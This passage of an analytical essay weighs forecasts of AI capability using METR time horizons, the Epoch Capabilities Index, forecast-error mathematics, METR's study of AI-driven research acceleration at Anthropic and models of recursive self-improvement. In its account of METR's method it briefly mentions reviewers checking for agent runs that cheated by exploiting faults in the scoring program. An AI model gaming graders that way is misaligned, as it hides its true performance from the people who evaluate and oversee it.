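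In this example, a three-year forecast assumes about two more advances of that size at the slower pace, or three at the faster one. Ge and colleagues similarly think that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that fitting a curve to past data can't settle this.

They also prove what happens when no new methods arrive. Take k technologies that multiply one another's effects, each following a logistic curve, with midpoints spaced α apart. Between the first midpoint and the last, their combined performance at time x is roughly

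f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

Differentiating the logarithm of total performance gives a growth rate of about k − x/α. With five technologies (k = 5), the growth rate starts at about 5 and falls by 1 each time another technology passes its midpoint. Total performance keeps rising until the end, but its line on a logarithmic chart becomes less steep well before it goes flat.

The doubling time of METR's trend line has fallen from seven months to 89 days since 2024, whereas we would expect growth from a fixed set of ageing technologies to slow. New methods, such as reasoning, may explain the faster growth. Developers may also have increased their spending, which would have different consequences for the forecast.

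To see why, suppose that the time horizon grows in proportion to some power a of the inputs, such as computing power and research staff:

horizon growth rate = a × input growth rate

Suppose the horizon is proportional to inputs raised to the power a. If inputs grow fourfold a year and the horizon grows eightfold, a is 1.5. If inputs then only double each year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold a year, and its doubling time rises from four months to eight. If inputs stay constant, the horizon stops growing, even if companies are still spending large sums. The model is too simple, since researchers can find better methods without a larger budget, but a trend that depends on rising inputs does weaken when they stop rising.

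Inputs that grow fourfold a year are 64 times as large after three years. A company that spends $1 billion on training today would need $64 billion by then, unless computing became cheaper, and at some point money, chips or electricity would run short. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI. If they are right, anyone who extrapolates the faster trend is also forecasting several more years of rapidly rising budgets.

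The chart alone can't show whether inputs or better methods are driving progress. Similarly, when production grows steadily, cost data can't show whether costs follow an experience curve or a simple time trend.

### How uncertain a three-year forecast is

If nobody can predict the ceiling or the next breakthrough from the data, we can still estimate how far off trend forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for these errors by modeling technology costs as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation s.

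A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it for t years. The variance of the forecast error, in logarithms, is

s² · (t + t²/m)

The term t comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term t²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. For a three-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket is 3 + 9/5 = 4.8, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is √4.8 · s, or about 2.2 times a typical yearly shock. Using 16 yearly changes would reduce this only to about 1.9 times, because most of the uncertainty comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. For a ten-year forecast from five changes, the standard deviation is about 5.5 times s.

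The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same few years, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2 for five changes. The ranges should therefore come from Student's t-distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability than a normal distribution does.

The table applies the formula to a quantity that has doubled every seven months for five years, which gives a central forecast of 35-fold growth over the next three years. The values of s come from three technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data.

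| Yearly shocks as large as for | s | 80% range for three-year growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.15 | 21 to 58 times | 14 to 88 times |
| Hard disks | 0.32 | 12 to 103 times | 5 to 250 times |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 2 to 570 times | 0.2 to 5,500 times |

AI probably belongs near the bottom of the table. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and the fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by more than half every year. The horizons Lee lists for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest an s of about 0.7. This figure is very rough because it comes from only three intervals and part of it is measurement error, but it is much closer to the value for DNA sequencing than to the value for solar panels.

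The true ranges may be wider still. In the cost data, an unusually good or bad year was often followed by another of the same kind, and allowing for this makes the standard deviation of a three-year forecast roughly a quarter larger. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their 66 technologies because these had shown no clear improvement over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

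For the remaining technologies, though, they found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of the trend in forecasts of up to 11 years. Costs sometimes fell faster than expected and sometimes more slowly. This supports Schrittwieser's use of the trend as the central forecast over a few years, even though all growth eventually ends, but it doesn't support a narrow range around that forecast.

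Large uncertainty about task length becomes smaller when translated into a share of office work. In the earlier illustration with evenly spread tasks, each doubling of task length put about 6% of the work within AI's reach. The 80% range for hard disks then translates into a gain of 23 to 42 percentage points in three years, and the range for DNA sequencing into a gain of 7 to 58. With a range that wide, the trend line can't settle whether AI will do more than half of all computer-based work to a professional standard, as Claim A requires.

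## What the measured trend in AI capability shows

Forecasts of rapid automation usually extrapolate either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Both trends became steeper in 2024 and have risen fairly steadily since, at least for released models. They are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how much office work it can do.

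### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take 16 hours or more. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR measures how long the tasks take by paying skilled people to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks where it has no reliable measurements.

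Next, an AI agent attempts every task six times, with a limit on how long it can work. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, or h / 4^(1/b). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper on the method, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

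This is also a logistic curve, but it compares short and long tasks for a single model, so it isn't evidence about whether AI progress will level off.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks that vary in reliability. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can hand over the tasks it always completes if she can tell which ones they are.

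### The series and its doubling times

The table shows how METR's 50% horizon has grown. The values come from different editions of the test, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
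| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. It is about 207 days, or seven months, for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. News reports such as Newsroom America's usually give about four months, which is closest to the 131-day figure.

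The table shows the same speed-up. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the growth rate itself increased. Measuring the horizon in human time understates this acceleration, if anything, because much of the earlier growth fell in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

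The acceleration may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the January 2026 figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for correct answers, at the same rate. While this training used a small part of the computing budget, companies could expand it quickly by moving resources from elsewhere. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The argument is reasonable, but the public data up to September 2026 don't show such a slowdown.

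### How uncertain the horizons are

METR's estimate of a given model's time horizon can change a lot. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR revised the tasks, and the estimate rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In April, Lee put GPT-5's horizon at about three hours.

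The March correction hardly affects the trend. At a doubling time of 89 days, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Even if the 20% reduction applied to the newest model but not the oldest, it would remove only a third of a doubling and raise the doubling time to about 93 days.

A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date of any milestone by about five months if horizons double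 every four months.

The human times have two known errors, which bias the horizons in opposite directions. METR counts only successful attempts, so it leaves out people who struggled and gave up. Including them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But METR also thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project and a regular employee would be faster.

METR's measured growth rate would be too low if the people who did the hardest tasks were also the most skilled. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and METR would have underestimated the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

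The largest problem is a shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs a sufficient number of tasks that the model fails. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but had timed humans on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged test as already "nearly saturated".

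*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, gives the example of a set of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. With so few tasks, a handful of lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate by hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 95% range for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it added no more models to its tracker between May and mid-August. We therefore can't infer much from "at least 16 hours" about whether growth sped up or slowed down after February 2026.

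### How steady growth can cause a steep change at work

METR's curve also shows how a steadily growing horizon can quickly make AI useful for a particular kind of work. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. These numbers resemble those for Claude Mythos Preview, but they are only illustrative, since 16 hours is a lower bound for that model. They imply that b is ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or about 0.84. The chance of success on a 40-hour task is then

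1 / (1 + (40/16)^0.84) ≈ 32%

After three more doublings, the 50% horizon is 128 hours and the chance of success on the same task is about 73%. Three doublings take a year if horizons double every four months and 21 months if they double every seven. Using Naam's figure of four hours for the 80% horizon would change the two percentages only slightly, to 29% and 76%.

An AI's value to an employer can rise much faster than its success rate. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to check the AI's attempt at a 40-hour task and does the whole task herself if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability p and costs nothing to run, she saves an average of 40p − 10 hours.

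| 50% time horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | Hours saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 13% | −5 |
| 8 hours | 20% | −2 |
| 16 hours | 32% | 3 |
| 32 hours | 45% | 8 |
| 64 hours | 60% | 14 |
| 128 hours | 73% | 19 |

Using an AI with an eight-hour horizon for this task wastes time. After four doublings, to 128 hours, it saves nearly half of the employee's time. Between 16 and 128 hours, the success rate slightly more than doubles, but the time saved rises about sevenfold. A company could therefore have good reason to ignore AI for such work one year and give it much of that work the next, even though the technology improved at the same rate throughout.

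The change is still gradual for a forecast with a two-year deadline. On this curve, the success rate on a given task takes 4.7 doublings to rise from 20% to 80%, which is 19 months at the faster pace and 33 at the slower one. Automating work that can't tolerate mistakes would take longer, because the same curve puts the 99% horizon at only about four minutes, nearly eight doublings below the 50% horizon. That four-minute figure is not a reliable estimate. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

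### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't measure AI progress for long, because models eventually solve nearly all of its tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines 37 benchmarks of different difficulty into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The pace has hardly changed since that speedup. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The score rose by about 15 points a year between the first two models and about 16 points a year between the last two.

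Reasoning models account for much of the faster growth. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by six. This fits the idea that a series of different methods produces one long exponential trend. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because companies also moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

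The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November 2026. It is too early to tell from these releases whether the pace has changed, because a pace of 15 points a year would have raised the best score by about three points since early September, and Epoch AI's 90% ranges for single models are typically three to seven points wide.

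People who see a new acceleration in 2026 rely largely on evidence from models that companies use internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on unpublished evidence.

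The ECI and the time horizon show nearly the same pace for public models. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

Both measures may be biased towards work that is easy to check, which would weaken the evidence from their agreement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress on a fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, did not speed up in the same way. That test gives models no access to external tools, and companies have focused less on that setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

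### Whether the choice of scale makes growth look exponential

The ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, although both describe much the same models. If the ECI goes from 130 to 145 to 160 in two years, it grows linearly, but 2^(ECI/5) multiplies by eight each year. Both charts are correct, so it isn't obvious what people mean when they say that AI itself is improving exponentially.

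*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the question has no clear answer because AI capability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether ten extra points on a benchmark are the same improvement at the bottom as at the top. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The usefulness of a given success rate also depends on the task. A model that finds a new drug in one attempt out of a hundred could be very valuable, while one that gets 90% of salaries right would be useless for payroll.

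He is right about general capability, and his objection also affects claims about acceleration. Any series that keeps rising can become a straight line if we stretch and compress the scale in the right places. The size of the 2024 acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts it at 90% for the ECI and 40% for METR's time horizon. METR's own doubling times imply a larger change, since a doubling time of 89 days means growth 2.3 times as fast as one of 207 days. Part of that gap comes from the choice of dates, but there is no single correct number for how much AI progress sped up.

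The time horizon has the advantage of using a real unit, an hour of human work. A forecast that AI will succeed on half of all 40-hour software tasks by a certain date can be right or wrong whatever scale we use for intelligence. The forecast assumes only that the past relationship between release dates and task lengths will continue. But an AI with double the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

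### Whether the test tasks are too clean

A common objection to METR's chart is that its tasks are unlike real work, and METR itself describes them as much "cleaner", because they have precise instructions and a definite measure of success, and don't involve dealing with other people. METR considers a two-hour horizon closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone familiar with the project could do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, which METR doesn't claim.

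METR's own tests support the objection. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar impression of the company's research work, reporting that agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026.

METR's main answer is that models do worse on messier tasks but improve at them almost as fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* split the tasks by length and messiness and found that the trend did not depend much on which tasks were included. METR also tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where the horizon doubled in less than three months. This result deserves less weight because the human times were estimated rather than measured, and because the problems come from public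 software projects, so models may have seen some of the solutions during training.

A later study, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), looked beyond software. Horizons for software and reasoning doubled every two to six months, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. But horizons for operating a computer through its screen, as an office worker does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

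If the growth rates are similar, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a delay of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. That is roughly two years if the doubling time is four months, and three to four years if it is seven months. A 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to only 10 to 24 minutes of computer use. The gap may have narrowed since July 2025, because companies have worked hard on agents that use ordinary office programs. But even half that delay could determine whether AI can do most computer-based tasks by the end of 2028, as claim A requires, so similar growth rates are not enough to defend the forecast.

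The newer METR tests by Kinniment and colleagues partly address the objection because they include more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment about AI research. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised by these results, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Forecasters cannot tell from a score of zero whether models are close to designing a useful test or several years away from it, and they cannot calculate a doubling time until models start to succeed.

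## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People who see a new acceleration in unreleased models usually attribute it to AI now helping researchers build better AI. If the better AI then helps them even more, progress could keep getting faster. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

The best evidence comes from METR, which studied AI development inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This is fairly good evidence that one leading company has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up.

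### What METR measured

Anthropic gave METR far more access than outsiders normally get. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

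The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses item response theory, a method familiar from school testing. In a standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

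where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting this formula to all the results places every model and benchmark on one scale, so Anthropic can compare models that took different tests.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

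If models gained twice as many ECI points a year, their time horizons would double about every two months instead of every four, by the rule of thumb that converts points into time horizons. This conversion is rough, because scores on Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with public scores.

The estimate depends on a few recent models. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

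In the spring, Anthropic had even fewer models to fit. Its own fits gave a speed-up of 1.9 if the second line started at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 if it started one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second line was so short that a single large jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, mostly determined its slope.

METR's overall judgment is less precise than its confidence interval. It thinks the pace has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

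### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, a number METR considers very uncertain. METR is more confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because the computing power Anthropic uses for training grew no faster than before.

If Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has less than doubled the speed of its research. Without AI, Anthropic would still be working at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes its research about 2/1.2, or 1.7, times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

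AI probably contributed less at the start. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. In a passage apparently about Mythos Preview, which andsoitis posted on a discussion site, Anthropic attributed an early jump to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from AI. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution has grown since then.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their median estimate in February was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and their average estimate for Mythos Preview was that it quadrupled it. By October, those using the best internal model estimated that it multiplied their productivity by about 12, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

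METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Others doubted even the earlier figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it as a claim that AI is as useful as having every employee fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour, and calls this very unlikely.

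METR has reason to distrust such answers, because it found in an early 2025 experiment that developers' own estimates of their speed could be quite unreliable. Experienced software developers in that experiment took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI.

METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer AI. Developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero. The true benefit may be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI helps most. The participants were also open-source developers using models older than today's, so the results are a reason for caution about self-reports, not an estimate of the current effect at Anthropic.

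The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and that the code is no wordier, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

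A simple model, for illustration, shows how eight times the code could mean only about twice the research. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to

(code)^s · (other work)^(1 − s)

where s is the share of her time she spends coding. If she codes for a third of her time, eight times as much code makes her 8^(1/3), or two, times as productive. If she codes for a fifth of her time, the gain is only about 1.5.

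A company also speeds up less than its researchers do. If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. The employees' twelvefold gain is therefore compatible with METR's doubling if the twelvefold gain applies only to the parts of the job where AI is most useful.

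### Other explanations for the faster pace

Imas and Garicano attribute the acceleration to faster growth in inputs. This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems to, because training compute is the only input METR confidently ruled out. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions another possible cause, that Anthropic may have hired more researchers. Anthropic's AI agents are also an input. If they contribute more partly because the company pays for more of them, further acceleration depends on a growing budget as well as on better models.

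Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already proved, and METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, Anthropic's old pace was about 15.5 index points a year according to its spring figures, close to the pace of the best public models on Epoch AI's index. The two scales differ, so this is only a rough check. If catching up explains much of the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should slow in 2027, because its best public model was already level with OpenAI's in November.

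The type of task is a more serious limitation for forecasts about office work. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR warns that AI may not have improved as quickly at messier work. The index could also understate AI's effects. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's translation of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

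Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right extensively. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Xataka, the cuts included forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the separate contributions of computing power, data and algorithms.

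Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers disagree about it. Seeing that evidence therefore might not make the conclusion more certain.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

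Anthropic has an interest in appearing to make fast progress, since it was preparing to go public when the report came out. But METR has not always accepted Anthropic's claims about itself. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, it found inadequate support for the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### When research feedback sustains itself

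A company can work twice as fast thanks to AI without entering a loop in which progress keeps accelerating. The difference depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists can represent this with a simple growth model:

g = c · R^l · A^(−b)

Here A is the level of AI capability, measured for example by the time horizon, and g is its growth rate. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent l measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder further progress becomes as AI improves.

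Now suppose AI does the research, and the effort it supplies is proportional to A^k. Substituting this for R gives

g ∝ A^(l·k − b)

Growth speeds up if l·k is greater than b, slows down if it is smaller, and stays exponential if the two are equal. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(l·k − b).

If l = 0.5, b = 0.3 and k = 1, then l·k − b is 0.2. When AI becomes twice as capable, research effort doubles, which alone would raise the growth rate by 41%. Harder problems reduce the increase to 15%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months.

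If k is 0.2 instead, l·k − b is −0.2. Each doubling of AI's capability then adds only 15% to research effort, and growth slows by 13%. Successive doublings take 12, 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months. AI's increasing help keeps progress from slowing even more, but the feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration.

Over three years, the strong loop gives about 12-fold growth and the weak loop about sixfold, compared with eightfold at a steady pace. The gap is much larger if the first doubling takes only four months. The weak loop then gives about 70-fold growth, compared with 512-fold at a steady pace. Growth in the strong loop becomes infinite after 31 months, so some other limit would have to slow it before then.

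A loop can also start weak and become strong. While people still do part of the research, a 1% improvement in AI raises total effort by only k·s%, where s is the share of the effort that AI supplies. If other inputs stay constant, the condition for acceleration becomes

l·k·s > b

With l = 0.5, k = 1 and b = 0.3, growth speeds up only once AI supplies more than 60% of the effort. Below that share, a forecaster could be right that AI's help is not yet enough to sustain acceleration, but wrong to assume that this will still be true the following year.

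Nobody has measured these exponents well enough to apply the condition to Anthropic. A July 2026 commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes* discusses a paper that models whether such feedback could become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The main result of METR's study can't answer that question, because a single slope after October 2025 shows only the average pace since then, not whether the pace was still rising.

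METR sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration, based on several findings. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen. AI's contribution seems to be growing, some of the growth rates METR examined had recently increased again, and METR saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own. METR was also told during the study that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted people, which left much of the work still to be automated.

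Forecasts of when AI research will be fully or almost fully automated differ by several years. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A simple model that Kwa described in February 2026 put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

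### What a faster pace would mean by 2029

The table shows how much progress different paces would produce, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's old rate.

| Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 | Progress in two years | Progress in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Twice as fast | 4 years | 6 years |
| Three times as fast | 6 years | 9 years |
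| Twice as fast in the first year, then doubling every year | 6 years | 14 years |

Even a one-time doubling of the pace of progress could decide whether claim A comes true by the end of 2028. If computer use is still 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind software, it would reach software's current level between autumn 2028 and early 2029 with a doubling time of four months, or around the end of 2027 with a doubling time of two months.

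This calculation assumes that the faster pace extends to other companies and to ordinary computer use, but METR's study doesn't show either. The result justifies raising the probability of claim A without settling it.

The last row of the table is much harder to believe. Fourteen years of progress at three doublings a year would raise a 16-hour time horizon to about 35 billion years of full-time work. Either the pace would stop rising long before that, or the time horizon would stop being a meaningful measure. One observed doubling is therefore not enough to forecast continued acceleration without evidence about the strength of the feedback.

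Reasoning models also brought a single, lasting increase in the pace of progress, along with what Epoch AI found to be a one-off jump in performance. The speed-up at Anthropic could be another such increase in pace.

### What could slow the loop

AI can write code quickly, but researchers still have to test whether a new training method works, and the larger tests take many chips and a lot of time. If experiments take up half of a project's time, doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Better AI can raise this limit by choosing experiments more carefully or designing them to need less computing power or time, but it can't remove the limit.

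Computing power is also expensive. Running experiments, running AI agents and serving paying customers all require chips, and more chips need more electricity. New power stations and grid connections can take years to build, so AI's help with research does little to speed them up within three years.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The conclusion also covers only the 12 months after the study, which end in October 2027, more than a year before the earlier deadline for claim A.

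*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing budget. This had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026. That does not rule out a slowdown in 2027, but it suggests that better methods can make up for slower growth in computing power for a while.

Companies could also choose to slow down. On 12 September 2026, while METR was working at Anthropic, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He proposed access for outside evaluators similar to an employee's, common safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries, and global coordination. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

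Such support doesn't yet mean a slower pace. Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October, either shortly before Amodei's essay or after it. Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used it heavily for its own coding.

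A short pause in training would have only a small effect on a three-year forecast. If Anthropic keeps working at twice its old pace, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate in three years, and a one-month pause would reduce that by two months. To bring its average pace back to the old level, it would have to pause for six months of every year.

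## How benchmark gains carry over to real work

Anthropic's speed-up appears on tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Employers need work that a client or colleague will accept, and AI working alone usually still fails to meet that standard. But its success rate is rising quickly, so a poor result in 2026 is only weak evidence of how well it will do in 2028.

### Freelance projects with human judges

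The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) resembles the test proposed earlier for claim A, that AI can do most computer-based tasks to a professional standard. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

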